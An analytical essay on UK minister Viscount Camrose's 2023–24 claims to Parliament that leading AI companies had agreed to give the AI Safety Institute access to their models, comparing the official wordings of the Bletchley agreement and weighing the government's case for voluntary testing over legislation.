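# Viscount Camrose and voluntary access to AI models for the UK AI Safety Institute, 2023–24

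## What the AI companies agreed with the UK government in 2023

Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry) was the United Kingdom's Minister for AI and Intellectual Property from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024, the last sixteen months of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. The UK government's *Viscount Camrose* page gives these dates and his rank, Parliamentary Under Secretary of State, which is the lowest of the three grades of minister. His duties included supporting the government's AI programme in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, and handling all of his department's business there, according to *The Viscount Camrose*, a profile by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sunak announced the deals with the AI companies, and Camrose had to explain them to the Lords. He told the house that the largest companies had agreed to hand over their models for safety evaluation,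 and that it was too early to legislate. How accurate the first claim was depends on what the companies had agreed, which the government described in several different ways during 2023.

Camrose's department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in early 2023 and which ran AI policy. It also took on intellectual property after the government disbanded an older business department, according to *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) by CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' institute. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would share out DSIT's functions among other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

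The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the part of DSIT that tested frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that were among the most capable of their time. Sunak launched it on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, explained the reasons for it a week later in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that companies in a rush to market should not be "marking their own homework", and that the science of testing was so young that it needed public money. The government had committed £100 million for that financial year and the next. A note on the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records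 that AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for it from DSIT in 2026.

### Five questions about access

Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test a model before the company releases it. That could mean an afternoon with a chatbot or several months with the model itself, so a promise of access is hard to judge without the answers to five questions.

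1. Which model? A company might offer its next flagship, or only a minor update. In 2023 British officials mostly spoke of the "next generation", by which they meant the models they expected in 2024.

2. How long before release? Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told the Commons committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it, largely with its own staff. He expected commercial pressure to squeeze that period for later models, since every month of testing keeps a product from its customers.

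3. In what form? Through a chat interface, testers can only type requests, as a customer would. With fine-tuning, they can train the model further on data of their own, for instance in biology, and see what it then becomes able to do. The fullest form is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.

4. On what terms? Voluntary access is access that a company gives by choice and can withdraw without breaking any law. Mandatory access is access that a company must give under a statute, with a penalty for refusal. A contract can make a voluntary arrangement firmer and settle details such as confidentiality, but the company still chooses whether to sign.

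5. With what effect on release? A company might wait for the results and fix what testers find, or it might release the model on the planned day regardless. AISI could not forbid a release. The trade body techUK (2024) described it as an evaluator rather than a regulator, and noted that it did not mean its tests to certify a system as safe or unsafe.

### The promise of June 2023

The first public promise came on 12 June, five months before the summit. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told technology companies that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The aim was to build better evaluations and understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

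Early access suggests a model that the public does not yet have, but a company could give priority access to a model already on sale, by letting government researchers go ahead of ordinary customers or use it more heavily than them. Because the pledge was for early or priority access, the three companies could, on a loose reading, keep it without ever showing the government an unreleased model. Sunak named no model, period or form of access. He gave research as the purpose and did not say whether the access would affect a model's release. A week later it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

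Still, this was a promise by three named companies to one government. The text from Bletchley Park in November covered more companies but was much less specific about what they would do.

### The Bletchley testing statement

On 2 November 2023 Sunak chaired a closed session of governments and AI developers. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement (below, the Bletchley testing statement). It is Britain's account, as chair, of what the participants recognised and intended, and is not written as a contract or treaty.

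Ten countries and the European Union took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. China attended the rest of the summit but not this session. Clifford told the committee that the reason was jurisdiction, since Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve China. He also said Britain wanted to discuss "quite intrusive" testing only with countries it already worked with on security. The list of companies has ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so officials usually spoke of nine companies.

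The participants acknowledged that it is critical for developers to build frontier AI safely and for the risks of new models to be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". They made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models "developed within their countries", under local law and with the help of other governments where appropriate. The tests should cover harmful capabilities, especially those that affect national security and public safety. The participants also expressed a "shared ambition" to put all this into practice together.

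No named company undertakes in the document to give AISI a model. The closest passage describes AISI's first milestone, which was to build its evaluation process in time to assess the models due in 2024. But the UK set that milestone for itself, and AISI could have met it in full and still had no unreleased model to evaluate.

The phrase "developed within their countries" was a particular problem for Britain. Eight of the ten companies named have headquarters in the United States, Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Read literally, the phrase makes the American government responsible for ensuring that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models undergo outside testing. The participants added that this did not reduce governments' duty to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed. That statement preserves whatever powers Britain already had over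 models in use there, but it creates no right of access to a model before it is deployed.

AISI might learn of American results second-hand, since the governments planned to share the outcomes of evaluations with countries where a model would be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Britain had also agreed a partnership with the planned US AI Safety Institute, which the US government had announced only days earlier. To test an American model itself before release, AISI needed either the US government's help or the company's consent. The private arrangements that had begun in June therefore mattered more to it than anything in the November text.

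Sunak (2023) used firmer language in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, describing a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which the participants' statement had not mentioned. Quartz named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection among the companies concerned. Seven executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Nick Clegg of Meta, praised AISI in the press release announcing its launch. Several said they looked forward to working with it, but none promised it access to a model.

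### Three official versions

Within a week the government had put three descriptions of the agreement on the public record. The Bletchley testing statement describes the weakest commitment, the written ministerial statement to Parliament of 9 November a stronger one, and Clifford's evidence to the Commons committee on 8 November the strongest. The table compares them on the five questions, after a first row on who would do the testing.

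| | Bletchley testing statement | Written ministerial statement | Clifford's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Developers, with external evaluators whom governments see to | "Independent" testers; AISI in a separate sentence | Governments, including national security bodies |
| Which model? | The next generation | The next iteration of the companies' models | The next generation, expected in 2024 |
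| How long before release? | No period given | No period given | No period given |
| In what form? | Not stated | Not stated | The form the public will get; weights not requested |
| On what terms? | Not stated for companies | "Commitments", of unstated legal force | Non-binding |
| What effect on release? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; common standards hoped for in time |

In a written statement to the Commons, published as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Paul Scully, the Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, reported that participating companies had agreed that they "would support the next iteration of their models" in undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". The sentence comes almost word for word from the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which officials had published a week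 earlier. It goes further than the testing statement because the companies themselves agree to something. The agreement is fairly weak, though, because nobody defined "appropriate" and a company could support independent testing by hiring a contractor of its own choosing.

Scully also told Parliament that the UK had "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance to work with the Institute" to allow pre-deployment testing. This is the strongest written wording on AISI itself. If the companies made the commitments as he reported them, they had agreed in principle to let a British body test their models before release. But Scully paraphrased the commitments without quoting them or naming the companies. The Lords received the same text on the same day. The Lords version of *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names Scully as the minister who made the statement in the Commons but does not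 name the minister who repeated it in the Lords, although Camrose was responsible for DSIT business there.

Clifford, who had helped to prepare the summit, appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two days before his appointment ended. He called the outcome a landmark agreement between nine companies and the governments at the summit. He said the companies would "work with Governments, including national security actors, to do pre-deployment testing" for the most extreme risks before releasing their next generation of models. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether all the developers at the summit had agreed to give access to their models. Clifford replied that all nine had.

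When Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked whether the companies had agreed to full access, Clifford referred her to the statement from the summit's second day, which he said showed that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The published statement has no such sentence. Clifford may have been describing an understanding that everyone in the session shared, and he was well placed to know of one, but the statement does not support his account. A peer or MP who relied on his summary would have believed that the companies had signed a promise of access.

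Clifford was much more cautious about the agreement's force. "It is a non-binding agreement between the parties," he told Butler, adding that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though the government's position was that they had entered into it in good faith. His admission that it was non-binding is probably the most reliable part of his evidence, since he had every reason to make the deal sound solid. It also settled whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, which UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) had called unclear on the day. According to the chair's summary, several participants at Bletchley Park already thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set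 out plan for safety testing* that such commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

Clifford proposed that governments should be able to test a model in whatever mode the public will use it. Testers can test a chatbot as a chatbot, but they should fine-tune the model if customers will be able to, and they need the whole model if the company plans to publish it. AISI had therefore not asked the leading companies for their models' weights. Clifford's rule is sensible for judging what an ordinary user could do with a product at release. It is less useful for judging what could happen if someone stole the weights or the company opened up the model further after the tests.

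Clifford's account of the contracts is slightly inconsistent. He spoke of "the agreements that we have" with companies, under which access was logging-free, meaning that AISI's inputs would not be used in any future version of a model. Later in the same session he said the access agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs whose commitment Sunak had announced in June, were "very complex documents" still "being negotiated" because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Perhaps some interim terms were in force during the negotiations; he did say that AISI was getting access "at the moment", in the form that the public would have. The detailed terms with the three labs were therefore still unsettled five months after Sunak's announcement. Clifford mentioned no contracts with the other six companies.

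## What Camrose told Parliament about access

Camrose made his clearest claim about access to a House of Lords select committee on 28 November 2023. He hardly mentioned the subject in the Lords chamber. He spoke there about AI regulation or safety on at least seven days between June 2023 and May 2024, but did not say on any of them that companies had agreed to let the government test their models. Ministers have to answer briefly at question time, which makes it hard to explain an agreement, but on two of those days he gave a long closing speech in a debate and did not mention the agreement in either speech.

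### Before the summit

On 26 June 2023, two weeks after Sunak announced that three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked Camrose in the chamber how a "tentative and voluntary" policy fitted with the Prime Minister's warnings about AI. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of debates, Camrose defended the policy as agile and told another peer that the Foundation Model Taskforce, as the Frontier AI Taskforce was then called, would scan the horizon for risks and benefits. He did not mention the companies' promise, though it was relevant. His written answer of 3 July on "guardrails" for AI, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers the taskforce's £100 million and the coming summit but does not mention access either.

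He had more time to speak on 24 July, when he closed a debate on AI in the chamber. He told peers that the taskforce's chair would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and that all three ministers, including himself, had met the major AI developers (Hansard, 2023). He did not say what the developers had offered.

Camrose's earliest claim about access seems to be a written answer of 28 September, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had promised "deep access" to their models, which would give the taskforce's researchers all the tools they needed. Sunak had named the same three companies in June, but the word "deep" was new. It describes how much of a model the researchers could reach, and suggests more than typing questions into a chatbot. Camrose did not say how much more, or whether the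 models would be unreleased ones. His answer is fair enough as a report of a promise. He did not claim that the companies had given any access yet, and six weeks later Clifford told the Commons that the detailed agreements with the three were still under negotiation.

On 24 October, a week before the summit, the Labour peer Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked in the Lords about reports that the government wanted technology companies to sign up to voluntary guidelines at the summit. She asked why, if the reports were true, the government was not seeking something more robust. Camrose replied that the voluntary agreement was an American one, "secured with the White House". He meant the safety commitments that leading American AI companies had made to the Biden administration in July. He said Britain welcomed the agreement, "although it needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary", and that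 the summit would discuss this (Hansard, 2023).

This was a surprising thing to say, because a few minutes earlier he had told Lord Clement-Jones that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it without doing so prematurely. "Codified" alone could just mean written up as a code of practice, but a code that makes the commitments "non-voluntary" has to bind the companies somehow. He did not say who would codify them or under what law, and a British minister could hardly have codified an American agreement alone. He was also not talking about AISI's access to models, which the White House commitments did not cover. Still, he had identified the voluntary nature of a safety agreement as a defect. The agreement reached at Bletchley Park nine days later was also non-binding.

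### Safety policies in place of models

On 14 November, twelve days after the summit, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who was pressing for AI legislation, asked Camrose whether developers should at least have to publish the data on which they train their models. Camrose pointed instead to the safety policies that he said Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI "and others" had published at the Technology Secretary's request. He said these would feed "a race to the top", meaning that companies would compete to be safer, and that writing the practices into regulation was "something we continue to look at" (Hansard, 2023).

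A safety policy is a company's description of how it tests its models and handles their risks. Anyone can read it, which helps hold the company to its word, but it includes only what the company chose to write. Someone outside the company has to test a model to check whether it is as safe as the policy implies. Camrose did not mention on 14 November that companies had agreed to such tests, although his department had reported this to both Houses five days earlier.

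### The evidence of 28 November 2023

Two weeks later he appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the last public hearing of its inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Two DSIT officials sat with him: Lizzie Greenhalgh, who worked on AI regulation, and Sam Cannicott, who worked on AI capability. The committee published the transcript as *Large language models* (2023).

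Before the discussion reached access, Baroness Harding asked what AISI had done so far. Camrose pointed out that it was about a month old. He listed its preparations for the next summit, continuing work on evaluation, recruitment, contacts with the United States and Singapore, and support for an international scientific report. He did not name any model that AISI had received or tested. Cannicott added that judging what frontier models could do "at the moment really only sits in the hands of industry", and that the government was building the capability to take an independent view.

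The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the Lords, then said that regulators had told the committee both that they could cope with whatever was coming and that they had no idea what was coming. He asked whether Camrose would support mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Camrose said that the government had no objection in principle to legislation but lacked the evidence for it. He set no timetable, though he suspected that binding requirements would "inevitably" come at some point.

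The bishop then asked whether the voluntary commitments on safety testing were adequate. Camrose did not say whether they were, but replied that the largest AI labs had entered into them with the government and "have all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models". He presented the lack of compulsion as an advantage, a way to learn by trial and bring the industry along, although five weeks earlier he had wanted to make a voluntary agreement compulsory.

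To the bishop, this sounded like some control over the technology and none over the commercial drive behind it. Camrose did not accept that commerce was the principal driver. He believed the companies were working with the government in a spirit of openness, because "voluntarily and uniquely to us, they agreed to hand over their models". He did not mention the safety plans this time, and he now treated the companies' promise as evidence of good faith. That evidence is weak, because a company that wanted to put off legislation and expected to give as little as it could would have made the same promise as one that meant to cooperate fully.

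The bishop then asked what powers regulators had to require businesses to take part in tests before release. Camrose named no specific power, but said that he was "speculating slightly" and that it depended on the context, since what was permissible in a police force might not be in a marketing firm. Finally, the bishop asked what sanction businesses would face if they declined to implement the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that they might well be breaking an existing rule, in which case existing sanctions would apply. Otherwise, their refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate", and to "move quickly to do so".

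Greenhalgh supported him, saying the advantage of a non-statutory approach was that AISI could start at once, without waiting for legislation that "can take a while". Her wording was more careful than his. She said the companies were handing over their safety *policies* at the Technology Secretary's request, and she mentioned the voluntary agreements separately, without saying that they involved handing over models.

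The committee nevertheless seems to have taken Camrose at his word. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie began the next question by saying it was "all very well innovators handing over their models", then asked who would be liable for harm. Camrose answered the liability question but did not challenge her premise that innovators were handing over their models.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked whether Chinese companies had also signed up. "Not with us, anyway," said Camrose, adding that he did not know what they had arranged with their own government. He said the companies "on the list" were mostly American, apart from Mistral AI in France. Mistral had no part in the June promise, but it is on the list of companies that the UK government published with the Bletchley testing statement, so he meant the Bletchley companies when he said "the largest AI labs". In September he had claimed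 deep access to the models of three companies, and he was now telling peers that all ten companies on the list had agreed to hand over their models.

### Was there an agreement to hand over models?

Camrose made three claims in his answers to the bishop: that an agreement existed, that under it the companies would hand over their models, and that a refusal would lead to regulation. Some of these claims could be true even if others were false.

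The ministerial statement of 9 November, published by UK Parliament, lists a "joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after their release as one of the summit's results. Clifford had told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agreement was non-binding, and Camrose told the Lords committee that it was voluntary.

The claim about handing over models is much harder to defend. Handing over an AI model would mean giving someone else its weights, and none of the official wordings describes that. Even the ministerial statement describes the companies only as working with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing", which a company can do while keeping the model on its own servers. Twenty days earlier, Clifford had said that AISI had not asked the leading companies for their weights.

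The likeliest explanation is that Camrose was using "hand over" as shorthand for letting AISI run its tests. If so, his claim comes close to the ministerial statement and to Clifford's evidence that all nine companies had agreed to give access. It was still a bad choice of words, because it suggests that the companies had given up far more than they had, and he used it twice to a questioner who had said he was not an expert. He may also have conflated the models with safety plans, which companies had handed over in the sense that they had published them. By attaching "and models" to the same verb, he implied that the models had been handed over too.

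Unlike his colleagues, Camrose never said that the companies would provide their models before release. When the bishop brought up pre-release tests, Camrose did not say that the companies had agreed to them. Read literally, his words would also cover access to a model that had been on sale for months.

"Uniquely to us" is also doubtful, because the published terms never included exclusive access. The ministerial statement welcomes the companies' commitments to AISI and, in the same sentence, "commitments to work in partnership with other countries' Institutes, including the US". Britain could fairly have claimed to be first, since the June promise was made to Britain and AISI was further along in November 2023 than its planned American counterpart.

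### After the hearing

Camrose did not repeat the claim in the chamber. Six days later Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, asked there when legislation would follow the summit, and said the government's policy "may generously be described as masterly inactivity". If Camrose believed that every leading lab was handing over its models, that would have been a good answer. He talked instead about existing regulators, and when another peer asked about skills, he said that the government had gone from three years of PhD-level experience in AI safety to 150 (Hansard, 2023).

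In March 2024 the Lords debated a bill from Lord Holmes that would have created an AI regulator. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), Camrose told them that "voluntary measures on developers" were part of an approach that was "right for today". He did not tell them whether the developers were keeping to those measures. On 16 April he made a written statement to the Lords about a new partnership between the British and American institutes. The Commons version, in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), describes AISI as "conducting the world's first government evaluations of advanced AI systems". It names no company and does not specify unreleased models. The one joint test the partners planned was to be on "a publicly accessible model", which would require no special access.

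Lord Holmes complained on 10 May that it was "strange to put only a voluntary code" in place after a successful summit. Camrose replied that the non-statutory approach was still right for now (Hansard, *Third Reading*, 2024). He did not say how it was working.

### What would test the promise to regulate

The remaining claim, that a refusal would lead to regulation, was a prediction about what the government would do, and it cannot be confirmed or refuted from the official texts. The bishop had asked about businesses that ignored the government's safety *suggestions*, which might happen after a test. But his previous question was about making companies take part in tests, so it is reasonable to read Camrose's answer as covering a refusal of access too. Existing sanctions would have been little help against a company that kept an unreleased model from AISI, because it would only have been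 withdrawing from a voluntary arrangement. Any penalty would therefore have depended on the new regulation Camrose mentioned in the second half of his answer.

Camrose's promise would be fairly tested only if a company on the Bletchley list refused a request from AISI for access to a model before its release, and ministers knew about the refusal. The promise would have held if the government then proposed binding rules within a few months and gave the refusal as a reason, and failed if ministers went on saying that it was too early to legislate. Steady cooperation would not be evidence either way, because the companies might be cooperating to avoid regulation or might never have minded the tests.

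An outright refusal is easy to recognise, but a company has little reason to refuse when it can offer access only a few days before launch, only through a chat interface, or only to a minor model, and still say that it is cooperating. The published agreement set neither a period nor a form of access, so ministers had no agreed standard for calling any of these a breach. Tech Monitor, following the Financial Times, reported that the government was planning "tests" for when to legislate, and that it might do so if major developers failed to keep their safety commitments. When a parliamentarian asked how ministers would choose the criteria, the government named none in its written answer, published by UK Parliament, and promised more detail shortly.

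Greenhalgh had defended voluntary agreements by arguing that legislation is slow, but that slowness also weakens a threat to legislate. If a company refused access a month before a launch, the public would have the model long before Parliament had passed anything, so new rules could protect people only from later models. Camrose's government also left office seven months after he made his promise, and its successor was not bound by it.

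Parliament might not have learned of a refusal in any case. On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee that had questioned Clifford, asked the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether AISI had had access to the models developers were about to release, and whether developers had made changes at its request. Donelan said that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not say which ones, calling that "highly commercially sensitive information", and she did not say whether any developer had changed a model (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

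On 9 May, Camrose gave a written answer, number HL4070, to a question about how AISI would report its findings, risk analysis and recommendations to Parliament. He explained in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AISI reported to the Technology Secretary, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". AISI would publish findings where appropriate, after considering whether the information was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. He mentioned no duty to report which companies had or had not given access. A company could have refused AISI access without Parliament learning of it, unless the Technology Secretary chose to disclose the refusal.

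## Camrose's case against legislating, and the objections

Camrose was not against AI legislation as such. On 14 November 2023 Lord Bassam of Brighton, a Labour peer, asked him to commit to a bill. He replied that the government was "by no means anti legislation" and objected only to laws written before anyone fully understood the technology. His argument was about timing, and he made it piecemeal between October 2023 and May 2024, in answers to different people. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

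1. Nobody yet understands frontier AI well enough to regulate it. UK Parliament records Camrose telling the Lords so on 24 October 2023. On 28 November he added that the necessary evidence did not exist anywhere in the world.
2. A law made too early does little good and some harm. On 22 March 2024, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), he warned of measures that would be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date.
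3. Voluntary testing supplies the missing evidence. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from 28 November, he called the companies' commitments a scheme to "test and iterate", which would lead to "smarter interventions".
4. Voluntary testing can start at once and keeps the industry cooperative. His official Lizzie Greenhalgh made the first point at that hearing and he made the second.
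5. Parliament can act later if this fails. On 14 November he said the government might legislate once there was evidence of substantial risks that non-statutory measures could not deal with. Two weeks later he promised quick regulation after a refusal.

Camrose concluded that voluntary measures were right for the time being. This is sensible if all five premises hold, because waiting does little harm and avoids a bad law. But "regulate" covers very different kinds of law, and the premises are stronger arguments against some than others.

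### Rules for models and rules for access

Camrose's first premise is a good reason to delay a ban on releasing any model that gives serious help with making a biological weapon, but a poor reason to delay a law that only makes companies let AISI test their models before release. To write the ban, Parliament would need to know how to measure that help and how much is too much, and in 2023 nobody did. It could require testing without knowing what the tests would find, since the purpose of that law would be to find out.

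Camrose did not draw this distinction. On 14 November Lord Clement-Jones asked whether it embarrassed him that the government seemed keener to regulate London's pedicabs than AI. Camrose said it did not in the slightest, and quoted Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist at Meta, who had compared regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Meta was one of the companies that a law on frontier models would have bound. The comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because Britain did regulate commercial air travel in 1925. The Air Navigation Act of 1920 let ministers, among other things, arrange for accidents to be investigated. Nobody could have written safety rules for jet airliners then, but investigating crashes was useful straight away and helped later rule-makers learn what to require.

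The Lords committee that had questioned Camrose did separate the two kinds of law. Its report of February 2024 called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to the technology lawyers' society SCL. But the committee was not eager to regulate. It warned, according to Tech Monitor, that Britain could fall behind because the government's focus on safety was too narrow. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, told the Lords in March that she could not support a new AI authority and did not want Britain to rush into detailed law as the European Union had. She still wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models, as long as they did not shut small companies out of the market. A person could therefore agree with most of what Camrose said about premature legislation and still want compulsory tests.

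DSIT rejected the committee's findings in a statement a few days before the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave evidence to it on 6 February. Asked why, Donelan said that the two sides had a lot in common but did not align perfectly. She also put the worry about obsolete law best, saying that ministers did not want to bind themselves with something "out of date by the time that it becomes a law" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

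That worry partly applies to an access duty. An Act would have to define which models it covered, how long before release companies must give them to testers, and in what form. A definition based on model size, for example, could soon miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous. But Parliament commonly handles this problem by putting the duty in an Act and letting ministers update the definitions by regulations. I think the risk of obsolescence is only a reason to draft an access duty flexibly.

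### The Holmes bill

On 22 March 2024, Camrose gave his fullest defence of waiting to legislate, in reply to Lord Holmes's private member's bill, which dealt mostly with matters other than access to models. According to Holmes's clause-by-clause account in Hansard, the bill would have created an AI authority to look for gaps between existing regulators. It would also have given legal force to the principles in the government's March 2023 white paper, which left AI to those regulators. Organisations would have needed an "AI responsible officer", and suppliers would have had to label products and services that used AI.

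None of this would have given AISI an unreleased model. The closest provision, in clause 5, would have required businesses that develop or use AI to open their systems to auditors accredited by the new authority. This was a form of mandatory access, but it was not tied to a model's release, and Camrose did not discuss it. He rejected the authority, preferring a unit inside DSIT for now, and said it was "too soon" to require responsible officers even at the developers of the most capable systems. He therefore did not directly reject mandatory access in the speech. His reason for delay, that the government needed to know more about the risks and how to reduce them, would also have applied to an access duty, though much less strongly.

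Holmes asked what the government would know in twelve months that it did not already know about matters such as consumer protection and citizens' rights. This objection is strong where the harm is already visible, as when software rejects a job applicant who has no way to appeal. It is weaker for frontier models, because the government could learn a good deal about them from a year of testing.

Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained in March and again on 10 May that Britain was losing the momentum of Sunak's early lead. Camrose disagreed, pointing to the summit that Britain was about to host with South Korea, and said there was "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment". Empey's complaint was more about leadership than evidence, but it does expose a gap in Camrose's argument, which covered the drawbacks of legislating too early but never those of legislating too late, such as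 the release of dangerous models that nobody outside the company had tested.

Lord Browne of Ladyton had raised a different objection in November. He said companies would obey American and European rules to trade in those markets, leaving Britain with "external regulation and none of our own". Camrose answered that British rules would be compatible with other countries' and that AI was already subject to data protection, equality and competition law, among others. Those laws govern much of what people do with AI, but he did not suggest that any of them gave AISI the right to test a model before release.

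### Who controls the evidence

The government wanted AISI to produce evidence about the risks before it legislated. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* puts understanding the risks before developing the regulatory framework, as does a written answer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in early 2024. But AISI could test unreleased models only if the companies let it. A company that withheld a model would also withhold evidence that might justify a law requiring access. The company with the most worrying model would have the most to lose from a test, and so the most reason to refuse one.

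Camrose had denied that commerce was the principal driver, but by February 2024, ten weeks later, ministers had partly conceded the point about motives. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, read to the Lords from the government's response to its white paper consultation. In it, the government warned of "intense competition" to release more capable systems and accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

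There are two decent replies to this objection. AISI could learn a lot from models already on sale and from other research, and on 14 November Camrose mentioned the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio as a basis for future law. His promise to regulate after a refusal would also remove the circularity, if ministers kept it. But he never said how much understanding would be enough. A government can always learn more about a technology that keeps changing, so a promise to legislate once understanding has "matured" doesn't set a date or a test for when to act.

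Others had lost patience by then. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands". In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued for replacing the voluntary approach with statutory powers. That month the Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

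### Acting later

Greenhalgh's point about speed is a good reason to start with voluntary tests, but the government could have drafted a bill at the same time. Because legislation is slow, ministers could have kept Camrose's promise of quick regulation only by preparing for companies to refuse access. They could have had a bill ready or asked Parliament for a reserve power to make access compulsory if cooperation failed, but Camrose offered neither in these exchanges.

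A copyright dispute gives some idea of how the government responded when a voluntary scheme failed. On 28 November Camrose told the Lords committee that he wanted AI developers and rights holders to agree a voluntary code on the use of copyrighted work. If they could not, he said, the government would have to consider other means, "which may include legislation". Stowell told the Lords that the government had abandoned the process by 22 March, apparently with nothing more ambitious to replace it. Camrose promised an update "soon". Copyright is probably harder to settle than access, since it sets two large industries against each other, but the case hardly supports the idea that the government would legislate quickly if voluntary access failed.

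### Foreign companies and goodwill

The government had better arguments than the lack of evidence. Most of the companies were American, and a British law can reach them mainly through their offices, staff and sales in Britain. A company that disliked the law could launch its models later in Britain, or not at all. If it published a model's weights abroad, people in Britain could download them anyway. Camrose made a similar point about deepfakes on 24 October 2023, when he said he could see no way to ban the technology unilaterally because people could develop it anywhere on earth. A law could still be useful despite this difficulty, because companies that want British customers have a reason to comply, just as Browne expected them to comply with European law.

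A willing company can also give testers its engineers' time, early warning of a launch and versions of a model without the usual safeguards, while a company under compulsion might give only what its lawyers said the Act required. Companies could still cooperate beyond a legal minimum, but imposing one could damage relations, and nobody can predict by how much.

Relying on companies' goodwill also gives a government a reason not to criticise them. Stowell asked Camrose in November how he would avoid regulatory capture, in which the industry comes to steer the people meant to oversee it. He talked about helping new companies to compete and did not address his department's reliance on the existing ones.

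These two arguments also don't depend on timing, because more evidence about the risks would not bring American companies under British jurisdiction or make them less opposed to compulsion. The arguments count against mandatory access in general, whereas Camrose said only that it was too early to legislate.

### The bill that Labour promised

The government's white paper response of 6 February 2024 said that every country would eventually need to legislate. Camrose repeated this in a written parliamentary answer on 1 May and added that the government would not rush. On 29 April he had written that ministers had set out a case for "targeted binding measures" for the most powerful systems and would publish an update by the end of the year, according to UK Parliament. When a parliamentarian asked what the measures were, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated this text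 word for word and named none. The government lost the July election before the update was due.

Labour had promised to move faster. On 10 May 2024 Lord Leong told the Lords that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". The campaign group ControlAI reports that Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory.

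In office, the party's position was less clear. On 21 November 2024 the science minister, Lord Vallance, promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models, and said that legislation would put AISI on a statutory footing. But on mandatory safety testing, he said in the same speech that the voluntary approach was "the correct one", because it had made companies want to come to AISI (Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). The two statements are compatible, because an Act can establish AISI in law without giving it the power to demand access to models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim of the statutory footing as strengthening AISI's voluntary work with developers.

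The government promised a consultation on its proposals "shortly". It was still preparing one on 21 July 2025, when its minister told the Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Hansard). That answer resembles Camrose's position two years earlier.

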